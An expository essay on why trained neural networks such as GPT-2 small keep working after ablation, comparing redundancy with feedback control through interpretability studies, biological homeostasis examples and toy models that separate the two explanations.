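# Redundancy or control: why trained neural networks keep working after ablation

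## Ablation, recovery and the two explanations

Ablation is a standard way of finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher replaces the output of one part with something uninformative, runs the network again and measures what has changed. The change is often small. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three components that copy the right name into the output and removed them all at once. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent.

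One explanation of such cases is redundancy, in which several parts of the network already carried the function, so it survived the loss of some of them. The other is control, in which some structure in the network detects the deviation and corrects it.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through twelve layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any layer, the vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

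Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) write to the stream. Attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text. GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, and the three name-copying components are attention heads in the later layers. MLPs work on one position at a time, using thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts it into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

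The natural measure for the name task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 in the intact model. When the difference for a sentence is exactly 3.56, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, because probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split a logit into contributions from individual components. But later components also read the stream, so changing one head changes the input to everything after it. Within a single forward pass, a later layer can compensate for what an earlier layer failed to write, but it cannot change the earlier layer's output.

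### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The simplest ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues suspected that later components use the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant offset. Removing that offset may disrupt the later components for reasons unrelated to the lost information. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that where a zero is very unusual, it can itself act as a strong signal to the components that receive it. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can therefore still harm performance, since it may push relevant later components outside their normal range. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the reduced model needed more components to perform well when the rest were zero-ablated than when they were mean-ablated.

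Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name belongs at this point but removed which name it was. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states the general rule that mean ablation and resampling both delete what varies across the reference set and keep what is constant. The choice of reference set therefore determines what is removed. The average can also be a vector that no sentence produces, such as a blend of many names.

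Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. The component does produce the replacement vector, but the rest of the network is still processing the original input. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the resulting combination of internal values may be impossible to reach on any input, and that this problem affects ablation in general. Newer variants reduce the problem without removing it. Optimal ablation, one of the methods that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares, replaces the output with a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's performance.

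Suppose a component takes one value on a true statement and another on the matching false one. Any replacement value then removes some amount of that true-or-false signal, or reverses it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call this amount the dose. They show that with the three usual ablation methods, the data determine the dose, which differs for every pair of prompts. Two laboratories that both report ablating the same head may therefore have weakened its signal by quite different amounts.

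*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares real ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size and at the same position, but unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance, which suggests that recovery is not just a reaction to being disturbed. The study tested only one vision model, of hybrid design, so the result may not carry over to language models.

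### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can help a prediction by directly raising the right token's score or by producing output that later components use. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used definitions from causal inference to distinguish the two. The direct effect is how much the prediction changes when researchers change the component's output but hold every other component at its value from the intact run. The total effect is how much the prediction changes after the same change when everything downstream recomputes. In practice, researchers measure the direct effect by passing the component's output through the unembedding, with the normalisation factor fixed.

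McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of removing components from a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, so something downstream was cancelling part of the loss. Without this cancellation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because removing a useful component should also harm the components that relied on it.

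Rushing and Nanda gave the missing part a definition that later work can share:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the observed change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect on that logit. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablation reduces that contribution to about zero, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have made up about three fifths of the head's lost contribution.

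The quantity does not explain how the repair happened. It rises whether a later head starts to supply the name or a later neuron stops working against the name. It can also exceed the head's original direct effect, which means the network does better on that token without the head. When it is negative for a head that had been helping, later components have got worse, which Rushing and Nanda classify as breakage.

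Behaviour can also survive ablation without self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the logit of the right name, and nothing downstream reacts to either. Removing one head lowers the logit by the full 0.5, so self-repair is zero, but the right name may still have the highest logit by a comfortable margin. This additive redundancy protects the answer, but the self-repair formula doesn't measure it.

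### Three timescales of recovery

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token. The weights do not change, and the network has no record of its intact state.

Recovery over generated text involves a loop that a single pass lacks, because a language model produces one token at a time and takes its own output back in as input. If an ablation causes a wrong word, later words can correct it, even though the component is still damaged.

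Further training is slower still, and it changes the weights. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the filters (pattern detectors) from one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and then trained the damaged network. One pass through the training images brought top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, back to within a percentage point of the original. The controller in this case is the training procedure, which compares outputs with correct answers and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Because that procedure is outside the network, recovery after retraining is weak evidence about whether a fixed network corrects itself.

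### Redundancy and control

On the redundancy account, the surviving parts of a network keep doing what they did before the ablation, rather than responding to it. They need not be copies of the lost part, since structurally different parts can produce the same output, a property called degeneracy. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour perfectly redundant modules, but noted that redundancy is easier to find on a narrow slice of the training data. For example, attention heads that do different things across all text can look interchangeable when tested only on naming the recipient of a drink.

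Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together from a small network that reads handwritten digits sometimes did more harm than the two separate removals combined. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the images of one digit only when both units were gone, so each unit had compensated for the loss of the other. Redundancy predicts this extra harm, but a backup that becomes active only after a loss would also produce it.

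The control explanation requires a more complex mechanism than redundancy does. A control structure reads a variable, compares it with a reference and acts to reduce the difference. The reference may be a stored set point. Finding only a settling point, where opposing influences happen to balance, would be a weaker finding. In the name task, some later component would have to detect that the name is missing from the residual stream and write it there.

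McGrath and colleagues came close to claiming this when they wrote of "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations". In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a particular later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. At the middle layers, that increase and a weakening of the late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If the remaining layers had simply kept working as before, their contributions would not have changed in this way, so the simplest form of redundancy cannot fully explain the recovery.

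Yet a changed output is weak evidence of a controller. Ablation removes something from the stream that every later component reads, and that alone will change their outputs. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this fully explains the changes. In four language models judging whether statements are true, most of the components they tested were already opposing the main signal before any ablation, in proportion to its strength. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like compensation. Ahmad and colleagues interpret this as a fixed coupling rather than a reaction to the ablation. Their evidence covers one true-or-false task and the GPT-2 name task, and the linear relation they found does not decide between the two explanations, because a simple proportional controller would also produce one.

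Several changes can contribute to recovery in one network at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one by one, from Pythia-410M, a small open language model. As the heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. A single recovery figure for that model would combine these two changes without showing either one separately.

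### Three senses of "designed"

Words like "repair" and "backup" suggest that somebody or something arranged for the recovery. That suggestion covers three separate claims.

Engineers might have built self-repair into the network. Nobody wrote backup heads into GPT-2, but dropout comes close to doing so, because it silences randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had made GPT-2 small robust to the loss of its heads. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in their Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, and considered the guess disproved. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

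Training might instead have produced the capacity because it corrects errors. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network in use is never ablated, so a defence against ablation looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that the defence helps during training. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates the breakage will do better, and the process would act as a "natural dropout". Evidence for this would have to come from training runs, for instance by showing that networks which suffer more such breakage end up repairing more.

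Alternatively, the recovery may only look purposeful. Rushing and Nanda report that they first assumed models repaired themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after examining the final normalisation step. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains, including the contributions to the right answer. Engineers added normalisation to stabilise training, so this recovery is a side effect. By a rough estimate, it restores about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other instances of recovery are also side effects, but they don't claim that all are.

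All three claims are about where the recovery came from, while redundancy and control are explanations of how it works. Evidence for one kind of claim does not support the other. For example, dropout could train a network to have redundant components without a controller, and a controller could arise as a side effect of training for something else.

### What is at stake for interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, commonly measure a component's importance by the damage its ablation causes. Recovery makes this measure too low for both the removed component and the one that compensates for it. Ablating the first causes little damage because the second makes up for the loss, and ablating the second causes little damage because it does little in the intact network.

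Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this on the GPT-2 name task. Removing the three name-copying heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing those heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the sensitivity of the output to it, and in the effect of ablating it alone. No score built from those measurements can then distinguish the two until the primary components are removed.

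Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a set of components that produces it. Wang and colleagues tested whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it performs like the whole model when run alone, and whether it is complete, meaning that it still resembles the whole model when the same parts are removed from both. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel and either suffices, a researcher who finds only one has a faithful but incomplete explanation. It predicts that the model will fail when that circuit is deleted, but the other circuit keeps the model working. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the name task reached 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference diverge from the model's by as much as 3.09, which is large compared with the intact model's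 3.56.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. Rushing and Nanda note that circuit researchers mostly need to know whether a component matters at all. Some components matter far more than others and repair is usually partial, so the biggest contributors should still stand out. Ablation is more likely to mislead for borderline components, and for narrow tasks on which repair may be almost complete.

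The two explanations also imply different ways to find the parts that a single ablation misses. Redundant parts are already active in the intact network, so researchers can observe them there and confirm that they overlap by removing them in groups. A backup that responds only to a deviation may contribute nothing until the network is damaged, in which case researchers can find it only by measuring the damaged network.

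## Homeostasis with and without a controller

The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within narrow ranges, although food, weather and exercise keep disturbing them. The physiologist Walter Cannon named this ability homeostasis in the 1920s. Later researchers had to work out whether a given steady level comes from a mechanism that measures and corrects it, or from flows that happen to balance. A version of this question arises when a neural network keeps working after ablation. The simplest mathematical cases show which observations can distinguish the two explanations.

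### A stock that settles by itself

A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as water in a tub or fat in a body. Suppose a stock $x$ gains a fixed amount $d$ per unit of time and loses half of whatever it currently holds:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = d - 0.5x$$

The stock $x$ stops changing when the inflow equals the loss, which happens at $x = 2d$. With an inflow of 10, the stock settles at 20. If someone suddenly adds another 10, the loss rises to 15 while the inflow stays at 10, so the stock falls back toward 20. The excess halves about every 1.4 units of time, and after five units $x$ is down to 20.8.

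The stock returns to 20 even though the number 20 appears nowhere in the equation. If the inflow drops to 5, the stock falls to 10 and returns there just as reliably after a push. Both levels are settling points, so an observer can't conclude from the recovery alone that something is defending the level.

### Adding a controller

The simplest way to hold the stock near a set point of 20 is a proportional controller, which adds a correction $u = K(20 - x)$ to the inflow. With $K = 2$ and the inflow down to 5, the stock rests at 18. Raising $K$ to 9.5 lifts it to 19.5, but no finite $K$ brings it to 20, because the correction would be zero there and the missing inflow has to be replaced constantly.

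Rearranging the equation for the proportional controller gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (d + 20K) - (0.5 + K)x$$

which is a leaky stock again, with a larger inflow and a faster leak. Nobody can tell from the path of $x$ alone whether it contains a proportional controller. To show that it does, a researcher has to find the part that reads $x$ and stop it from responding.

An integral controller adds up the gap over time and uses the running total as its correction:

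$$\frac{dx}{dt} = d + u - 0.5x, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = k(20 - x)$$

Here $u$ keeps changing as long as $x$ differs from 20, so the system can settle only at 20, whatever the inflow. When the inflow falls from 10 to 5, $u$ rises from 0 to 5 and replaces the lost inflow. The constant $k$ determines how $x$ returns to 20. With $k = 1/16$, $x$ first drops to about 12.6, then climbs back without overshooting and reaches 19.3 after 20 units of time. With $k = 1$, $x$ drops only to 16.4 but overshoots to 21.6 before it settles.

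| System | Resting level, inflow 10 | Resting level, inflow 5 | Correction at inflow 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky stock | 20 | 10 | none |
| Proportional control, $K = 2$ | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Integral control | 20 | 20 | 5 |

All three systems recover from a brief push, but the integral controller overshoots, unlike the plain leaky stock. After a push from 20 to 30, with $k = 1/16$, $x$ dips to about 18.6 before recovering, because $u$ has fallen in response to the excess. Only a lasting change, such as a permanent fall in the inflow, distinguishes the systems. After such a change, the integral controller returns $x$ to normal, but $u$ stays at an abnormal value of 5 long after the gap has closed. The controller therefore needs somewhere to store the accumulated correction.

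A system can also hold its level by measuring the disturbance instead of the stock. Suppose a mechanism measures the inflow and tops it up to 10. When the inflow drops to 5, the mechanism adds 5 and $x$ stays at 20. Engineers call this feedforward or open-loop compensation, and it works only for disturbances that the mechanism measures. If the leak rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the feedforward mechanism doesn't respond and $x$ drifts up to 25, whereas an integral controller lowers $u$ to −2 and brings $x$ back to 20. Doyle and Csete (2011) write in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* that open-loop control is adequate if there is truly no uncertainty, which is never the case in practice.

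### Body weight

Researchers have argued for decades about which of these systems describes body weight. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27 percent more energy than he burned. The daily surplus is roughly the energy needed to walk 150 metres. By itself, this close match is weak evidence of the finely tuned control system that people often infer from it, because a leaky stock at rest also has equal inflow and outflow.

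The set-point model, which goes back to a proposal by Kennedy in 1953, holds that fat tissue produces a signal that the brain compares with a target. If the signal is too low, appetite rises and energy expenditure falls until the signal matches the target. In 1994 researchers discovered leptin, a hormone from fat cells that acts on brain areas already linked to energy balance. People with a defective leptin gene eat enormously and become very obese. Responses to dieting and overfeeding also support the model. People tend to return to roughly their previous fatness afterwards, and Speakman and colleagues note that they do so faster than a passive system with constant average intake and expenditure would. Energy expenditure also changes in a way that resists the gain or loss of fat.

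The settling-point model needs no target. A larger body burns more energy, so weight gain raises the outflow until it matches the intake, as in the leaky stock. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, describe weight on this view as the result of many factors, with little active regulation towards a predefined value. A lasting rise in intake should then produce a lasting rise in weight, as has happened in many countries since the 1980s. The set-point model does not easily explain this trend. It also fails to explain why obesity is most common among the poor in rich countries and among the affluent in developing ones, or why people gain weight after they marry.

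Defenders of the set point can reply that the target has moved. Speakman and colleagues object that if the target shifts with social class, marriage and television, "then it is not a 'set' point". This is a good objection because a target that can be moved whenever the data require it is compatible with any data. But some targets probably do move. *Fatness and fitness*, which analyses fat storage with an evolutionary model, concludes that animals should have variable set points that adjust to conditions such as the season and the food supply. A moving target is a reasonable hypothesis when something other than the weight itself predicts where the target will move.

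The biology of the signal is also hard to reconcile with a set-point system. Obese people produce plenty of leptin, and leptin injections reduce weight by much less than one would expect if leptin were the system's main signal. The signals also swing within hours of a meal, while weight seems to balance over weeks or months. Speakman and colleagues compare this to a thermostat whose sensor someone keeps dousing with hot and cold water.

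One compromise is the dual intervention point model, in which control acts only when weight rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. Weight drifts freely between the limits, so the body would resist only large disturbances. According to *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018), there is no consensus on which model is right. Speakman and Hall's *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* lists a dynamic equilibrium model, in which the apparent regulation around a reference point is an illusion. So even though body weight is easy to measure, its tendency to return after a disturbance has not settled whether a controller exists.

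### How bacteria return to baseline

Bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards nutrients, is a much clearer case. *Escherichia coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction. When the nutrient level rises, the cell tumbles less and so keeps its direction for longer. Within minutes its tumbling rate returns to the old value even though the nutrient level is still high, so the return cannot be explained by the disturbance ending.

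The cell's receptors carry chemical tags called methyl groups, which make them more active. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, model how the enzyme CheR adds these groups and the enzyme CheB removes them. In the simplest version of an older model by Barkai and Leibler, CheR works at a constant rate $r$, while CheB acts only on active receptors. If $A$ is the receptors' activity and $m$ their methylation, then

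$$\frac{dm}{dt} = r - bA$$

where $b$ is the rate at which CheB removes tags per unit of activity. Methylation stops changing only when $A = r/b$. A rise in nutrient lowers the activity, methylation builds up in response, and the activity climbs back to $r/b$. The equation has the same form as the one for $u$ above, with the methyl groups as the store of accumulated correction.

The reference in this model, $r/b$, is a ratio of two enzyme rates. It counts as a set point because it does not depend on the nutrient level, whereas the resting level of a leaky stock depends directly on the inflow. No molecule stores this ratio, and no separate part performs a comparison. Anyone looking for a controller in a trained network should therefore not expect to find a stored target or a component whose only job is to compare.

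Experiments and theory by Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had shown that this return stays precise despite large changes in the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins involved. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, proved that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai-Leibler model. They also argued that perfect adaptation, an exact return to baseline while the stimulus persists, requires some form of integral control to be robust.

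Robustness matters because a feedforward mechanism can also produce an exact return if its parts happen to cancel, but a change in one of the rates would spoil the cancellation. An exact return that survives both a lasting disturbance and changes to the system's own constants is therefore strong evidence of integral control. A recovery that falls short of this supports a weaker conclusion. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* points out that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close may be good enough for a living cell. A strong proportional controller also comes close, as the resting level of 19.5 showed.

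### Neurons with a calcium target

In chemotaxis, one variable returns to one value by one route, whereas a neuron can reach the same firing rate with different mixes of ion channels in its membrane. This degeneracy makes compensation possible. When a neuron loses one kind of channel, a feedback mechanism can offset the loss by adjusting others.

Yang, Shakil and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal requirements for a neuron to coregulate many properties*, tested whether replacing one potassium current with another restores a neuron's normal firing. They blocked one potassium current in a neuron from the hippocampus, which made it fire faster, then used a computer-controlled electrode to supply a different one. The firing rate returned to normal, but the spikes were more regular than before the block and often came at different times. Supplying an imitation of the blocked current restored both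 the rate and the pattern. The data come from repeated trials on a single neuron. Because the experimenters supplied the replacement current, the experiment shows what compensation can do but not that neurons do it themselves.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a model neuron's firing rate jumped from 40 to about 93 spikes per second after the loss of a potassium channel. A feedback rule then brought the rate back to 40 by adjusting either a sodium channel or a leak channel. The two adjustments changed the energy efficiency of the spikes in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a neuron can regulate several properties together only if it has more adjustable channels than regulated properties.

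Fyon and Drion (2026), in *Controlled neuromodulation naturally interacts with homeostasis*, simulated neurons from the stomach circuit of crustaceans. In each model neuron, a controller compares the neuron's average calcium level with a target and scales all the channels up or down together. The researchers took 200 neurons with different channel mixes but similar steady firing, and abruptly changed two kinds of channel to make them fire in bursts. Calcium rose, and the controller brought it back to the target, but this correction often disrupted the firing pattern. Some neurons kept bursting, while others ended up with abnormal activity or with channel values that no real neuron would have. In most of them, the controller reduced one of the two altered channels to zero.

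When Fyon and Drion added a second, faster controller that held the channel ratios needed for bursting, the neurons returned to their calcium target and kept their new firing pattern. Each goal can be met by a set of channel mixes, and the two controllers can both succeed only where those sets overlap. The more degenerate a neuron is, the more likely the sets are to overlap.

A controller may thus fully regulate its own variable while the behaviour the researcher is studying gets worse. If later layers of a language model regulated the overall size of the residual stream, for example, an ablation might leave that size intact but make the answer wrong. The score of the right token would then recover partially and unevenly, and a researcher who measured only that score might overlook a controller that was working well.

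### Redundancy, degeneracy and distributed robustness

Biologists also have more than one account of robustness without a controller. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, use the word "redundancy" only for identical elements that perform the same function. Degenerate elements may produce the same output in one context and different outputs in another, like attention heads that look interchangeable only on the name task.

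Andreas Wagner drew a further distinction in *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness* (2005). An organism may survive a mutation because a second gene does the same job as the damaged one. It may also survive through what Wagner called distributed robustness, in which many parts with different jobs interact so that the system keeps working despite a change in any one of them, even though no part is a spare for another.

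One example is the gene network that maintains the borders between the segments of a fruit fly's body. Fernández and Solé, in *The role of computation in complex regulatory networks*, review simulations of this network with 48 unknown constants, such as the lifetimes of molecules and the rates at which they bind. Many different combinations of values produced the correct pattern. A simpler model, which included only which genes activate or inhibit which others, also reproduced the main behaviour. The wiring therefore seems to matter more than the exact properties of the parts. However, these results do not guarantee that the network would tolerate ablation, because deleting a gene is a more severe disturbance than changing a rate and alters the wiring itself.

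Distributed robustness requires no spare component, and it may or may not involve control. The interactions that absorb a change may include feedback loops, which form a control structure that no single part contains. Without feedback, the output is insensitive to most of its inputs. Failing to find a spare component in a trained network is therefore not by itself a reason to believe the network has a controller.

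### A simulated tissue that has both

In *Partial Redundancy and Morphological Homeostasis*, Brodsky (2016) simulated a sheet of cells, like those in an embryo, that must fold into a given shape and keep it, and then deliberately damaged the system. The simulation has both overlapping mechanisms and explicit controllers. Each region of the sheet has a target curvature. The cells estimate the region's actual curvature from their own bending and from the ratio of the region's area to its perimeter, and the difference between the target and the estimate drives two separate mechanisms.

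In the first mechanism, every cell changes the angle at which it bends relative to its neighbours. An integral controller keeps adjusting that angle while the error persists, up to a limit. In the second mechanism, cells pull on each other and change places, which tightens or widens the mouth of the region like a purse string. Bending alone tends to buckle the sheet, because cells must also rearrange before a flat surface can become a dome. Pulling alone lets the cells rearrange, but their continued movement relaxes the curve they have formed. Running both at once works far better than running either alone, even though only the shared error signal coordinates them.

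Brodsky grew a three-armed shape from a sphere at three levels of tissue stiffness, with at least 18 runs per condition. With both bending and pulling active, no run failed at any stiffness. With bending alone, no run failed on soft tissue, but 25 percent failed at medium stiffness and 20 percent on the stiffest tissue. With pulling alone, all runs succeeded on soft tissue and all failed at the two stiffer levels. Halving the pulling strength caused no failures, but the shape took longer to form. More complex shapes did worse, and often failed even on soft tissue when one mechanism was missing.

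A biologist who did these knockout experiments without knowing the design would get contradictory answers. On soft tissue, pulling and bending each look dispensable, but on stiffer tissue bending is essential and pulling makes the result reliable. The biologist could not infer from the failure rates that both mechanisms are closed loops or that they share a sensor, because two fixed mechanisms that ignored the error could also make up for each other's loss in some conditions but not others.

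Brodsky argues that partial redundancy also helps a system to maintain itself. Some disk arrays survive the failure of one drive without losing data and with hardly any loss of speed, so the owner often does not notice, and loses the data when a second drive fails. If the first failure visibly slowed the array, the owner would replace the drive. In the same way, partial redundancy gives a developing organism, or natural selection, an error signal that full redundancy would hide. The argument assumes that something responds to the loss by repairing the part, and a network with fixed weights has no such process.

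### Objections to set points and engineering terms

Some philosophers think this vocabulary misleads researchers. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, trace the problem to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control in animals and machines. Cannon's idea was that organisms keep their internal conditions fit for life, by whatever means. Cyberneticians redefined it as negative feedback around a set point, with the thermostat as the model case. Since then, researchers who see a variable stay roughly constant have tended to assume that there is a set point, a comparator and an effector, and to look for them.

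Bich and Menatti object that several interacting processes may produce a constant value that none of them targets. They also collect cases in which healthy regulation means change. In fever the body defends a higher temperature than usual, and hibernating mammals let theirs fall. Physiologists coined "rheostasis" for a defended level that shifts, and "allostasis" for regulation that adjusts before an expected demand. Bich and Menatti accept that feedback models are useful for particular mechanisms, but they object to treating one kind of mechanism as the whole phenomenon.

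Early in type 2 diabetes, the body responds less to insulin and compensates by producing more of it. Blood sugar looks normal, so doctors may miss the disease. The integral controller predicts this combination of a normal regulated variable and an abnormal correction, with $x$ at 20 and $u$ at 5. Bich and Menatti count this among the features that a feedback view obscures, but it is better evidence against looking only at the regulated variable than against feedback. Their general warning still holds, and it applies directly to ablation studies, where researchers have been tempted to speak of repair because the output is stable.

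In *Artifacts and Levels of Abstraction* (2022), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raises the wider worry that comparing brains with computers and other engineered devices can hide differences between organisms and machines. The comparison lets neuroscientists simplify the brain by describing what it computes apart from the biology that does the computing. It makes sense to ask for the function of a device's part and treat the rest as detail because an engineer decided what each part is for, but nobody made such decisions for the brain.

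The objection also applies to neural networks. Although people build them, nobody assigns a job to a particular attention head, so calling one a "backup" uses an engineer's term without an engineer's knowledge of what the part is for. The word "controller" carries the same risk, which is a reason to use it only where researchers can identify the controlled variable, its reference value and the corrective action.

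### Layers in place of time

The controllers described so far act on a quantity, then act again in response to the effect. A transformer's forward pass has no such loop, because each layer runs only once and cannot respond to the effect of its own output.

Depth can stand in for time, however. If $x_l$ is the residual stream before layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what that layer computes, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

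This is also how a computer solves an equation like the one for the leaky stock, by repeatedly adding a small change that depends on the current value. If every layer added $10 - 0.5x$, a stream displaced from 20 to 30 would be at 25 after one layer, 22.5 after two and 21.25 after three. Each layer takes the previous layer's output and removes half of the remaining displacement. This is real feedback, although it passes through a series of separate components instead of returning to the same one.

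Unlike a thermostat, which applies the same rule at every moment, a transformer has different weights in each layer. The layers can act as one controller only if training has given several of them compatible responses to the same deviation. They also have few steps to correct it. If a researcher ablates a head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, only that layer's MLP and the two later layers can respond. Even if each layer halved the deviation, a quarter of it would remain after two layers.

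Integral control is harder still to fit into the available depth. The residual stream could serve as its memory, since what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. One direction in the stream might carry the regulated quantity and another the accumulated correction. But the correction takes many layers to accumulate. With $k = 1/16$ and one step per layer, the integral controller from the worked example would have brought $x$ back only to about 17.5 by the twelfth layer after the fall in inflow. A trained network could use a better-tuned rule, but partial recovery in a shallow network would not rule out integral control.

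A single correction is a borderline case. A late head that detects a missing name and adds it meets part of the definition of a control structure, but it receives no feedback on the result. If no later component adjusts to the head's output, the correction amounts to one step of proportional control, and if it is too large, it will be just as wrong the next time. A closed loop across layers requires at least one more component that corrects less because the head has already corrected.

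A fixed reference, such as a typical size for the stream, could be built into the weights, much as the ratio of enzyme rates is built into the bacterium. But in the name task the right answer changes with every sentence, so the network would have to compute the reference from the text. After the ablation removes the heads that usually supply "Mary", a late component can restore it only if the information that "Mary" is the answer survives elsewhere in the stream. This kind of control therefore depends on redundant information, even if no second component was writing the answer in the intact network.

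If we treat depth as time, ablating a head is like the brief push in the worked example, from which every system recovers. It removes one contribution at one layer, and all the later layers keep the same weights and receive a stream that is off by a fixed amount. If those layers merely shrink deviations, the stream will drift back towards its usual course without a reference. An intervention that pushed the stream in the same direction at every later layer would correspond to the lasting fall in inflow.

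## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A network that keeps most of its output after an ablation may contain a working copy of the lost part, a backup that switches on, or a component that was already responding to the lost signal. Deleting one component can give the same result in all three cases. Other interventions distinguish some of these cases, and a two-component toy network is enough to show which ones.

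### Three toy designs

In both designs, the primary component writes $p = 2$, and the intact output $y$, which could be the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, is also 2. Only the second component differs.

In Design A it is a copy that always writes $q = 2$. The output has a ceiling, so having both adds nothing:

$$y = \min(p + q,\ 2)$$

In Design B it is a switched backup, which writes nothing as long as $p$ is at least 1:

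$$y = p + 1.2\cdot\max(0,\ 1 - p)$$

In Design C it is a linear reader, whose output rises steadily as $p$ falls. At $p = 2$ it happens to write zero:

$$y = p + (1.2 - 0.6p)$$

| Intervention | A: copy | B: switched backup | C: linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove only the second component | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove $p$ | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Halve $p$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
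| Remove $p$, freeze the second component | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Deleting one component

Removing only the second component changes nothing in any design, so a researcher who ranked components by the damage their removal causes would always discard it.

Removing $p$ leaves 1.2 in both B and C, so deletion cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a reader that responds in proportion. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair formula can't distinguish them either. In both designs the primary's direct contribution falls by 2 and the output by only 0.8, so self-repair is 1.2. Whether the copy gives a different result depends on its size. If it wrote 1.2 instead of 2, the ceiling would still hold the intact output at 2, and removing $p$ would leave 1.2 in all three designs.

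The test also assumes that the intervention removes the intended component, which is easy to get wrong in code. GPT-2 computes an output for each attention head, joins these outputs end to end and then mixes them with a single matrix. Zeroing a head-sized slice after the mixing removes a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports this error in an existing implementation.

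### Changing the dose

Halving $p$ gives outputs of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.6 in Designs A, B and C, so a single intermediate value of $p$ separates all three. The linear reader in Design C makes up 0.6 of the lost 1.0, while the backup in Design B has not yet switched on. As $p$ falls to 0, the output of Design C follows the line $y = 1.2 + 0.4p$. The output of Design B falls one for one with $p$ until $p$ reaches 1, then rises to 1.2 as $p$ falls to 0.

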